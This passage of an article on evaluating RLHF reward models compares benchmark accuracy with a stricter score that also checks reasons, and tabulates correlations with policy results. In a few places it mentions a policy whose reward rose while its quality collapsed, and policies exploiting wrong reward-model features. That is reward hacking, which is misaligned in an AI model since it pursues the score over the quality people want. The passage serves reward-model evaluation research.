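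| RewardBench 2 | 87.9% | 88.5% | 20.1% | 36.7% |
| HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% | 40.0% | 59.0% |
| PPE, human preference | 65.2% | 65.1% | 36.9% | 62.4% |

The team used each reward model to train a Qwen3-8B policy with PPO. The policy's response to each prompt earned +1 if the reward model rated it better than a reference response and −1 otherwise, with a penalty for excessive length. The reward rose steadily in both runs. On tests of science, code, instruction following and general conversation, the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

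Two runs can't show that the unsound reasons caused the collapse, because the reward models also differ in size and training. A comparison between two versions of an 8-billion-parameter reward model is less confounded. The team trained the first version to give correct verdicts and the second to give correct verdicts with sound reasons. Their accuracies differed by at most 0.6 points on the three benchmarks, but on HelpSteer3 the first gave unsound reasons for 44.6% of its correct verdicts and the second for 34.6%. The policy trained with the first version averaged 57.6 on the tests, and the policy trained with the second averaged 59.7. These are also single runs, so part of the gap may be chance.

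The paper also proposes a stricter score, which counts a verdict only if both the choice and the reason are right. This score correlated with policy results at 0.92 to 0.96, far better than accuracy alone. Much of that difference depends on one reward model, RRM-32B, and disappears when the correlations are recalculated from the published scores of the other six.

| Benchmark | Accuracy, all models | Stricter score, all models | Accuracy, without RRM-32B | Stricter score, without RRM-32B |
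|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 0.37 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.38 | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| PPE, human preference | 0.22 | 0.96 | 0.65 | 0.92 |

The stricter score still does better on all three benchmarks, but with six reward models the remaining differences could easily be due to chance. Accuracy is a fairly good predictor here, except when a reward model fails in a way that accuracy doesn't measure.

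The measure also relies heavily on one language model. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference reasons and then judged whether each reward model's explanation matched them. For RewardBench 2 and PPE, it wrote the reasons after seeing the label, so it would have justified a wrong label too. People checked its judgments on only 53 items, all with explanations by Qwen3-14B, and its F1 score, which combines missed matches and false ones, was 0.90. There can also be more than one good reason for a pair's label, and a reward model's written explanation may not be what determined its verdict.

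Conventional reward models output scores without explanations, so builders have to test them with controlled changes, such as RM-Bench's style grid or reWordBench's exchanged answer formats.

### Which measurements need the policy

Benchmark builders can cover part of each problem with a fixed set, but developers have to measure the rest on their own policy.

| Problem | What a fixed set can measure | What needs the policy |
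|---|---|---|
| Scores too close together | Score gaps between the benchmark's responses | Score variance on the policy's responses |
| Errors among the highest scores | Best-of-K curve, with many verified responses per prompt | True quality as training raises the score |
| Changing responses | Accuracy on responses from several existing models | Accuracy on responses saved during training |
| Wrong reasons | Match with reference reasons, or accuracy after controlled style changes | Whether the policy starts to exploit the wrong feature |

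Reward variance takes the least compute of the policy measurements. With 500 prompts and 16 responses to each, a developer generates 8,000 responses once, and every candidate reward model can score them. A candidate with low variance may need a different training recipe or much longer RLHF.

Measuring accuracy during training takes more work because someone has to label new responses. For math and code, answer keys and unit tests can provide most of the labels. For open-ended requests, a developer can have people compare a few hundred pairs from the start, middle and end of a short trial run. With 200 pairs at each point, the 95% interval around an accuracy of 75% is about ±6 points, which is narrow enough to detect a collapse but not a slow decline.

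Benchmark builders can publish the prompts, scoring code and labeling instructions for these policy measurements so that developers can run the same tests on their own policies. No single published number would be enough for any of the measurements, because the result changes with the policy.
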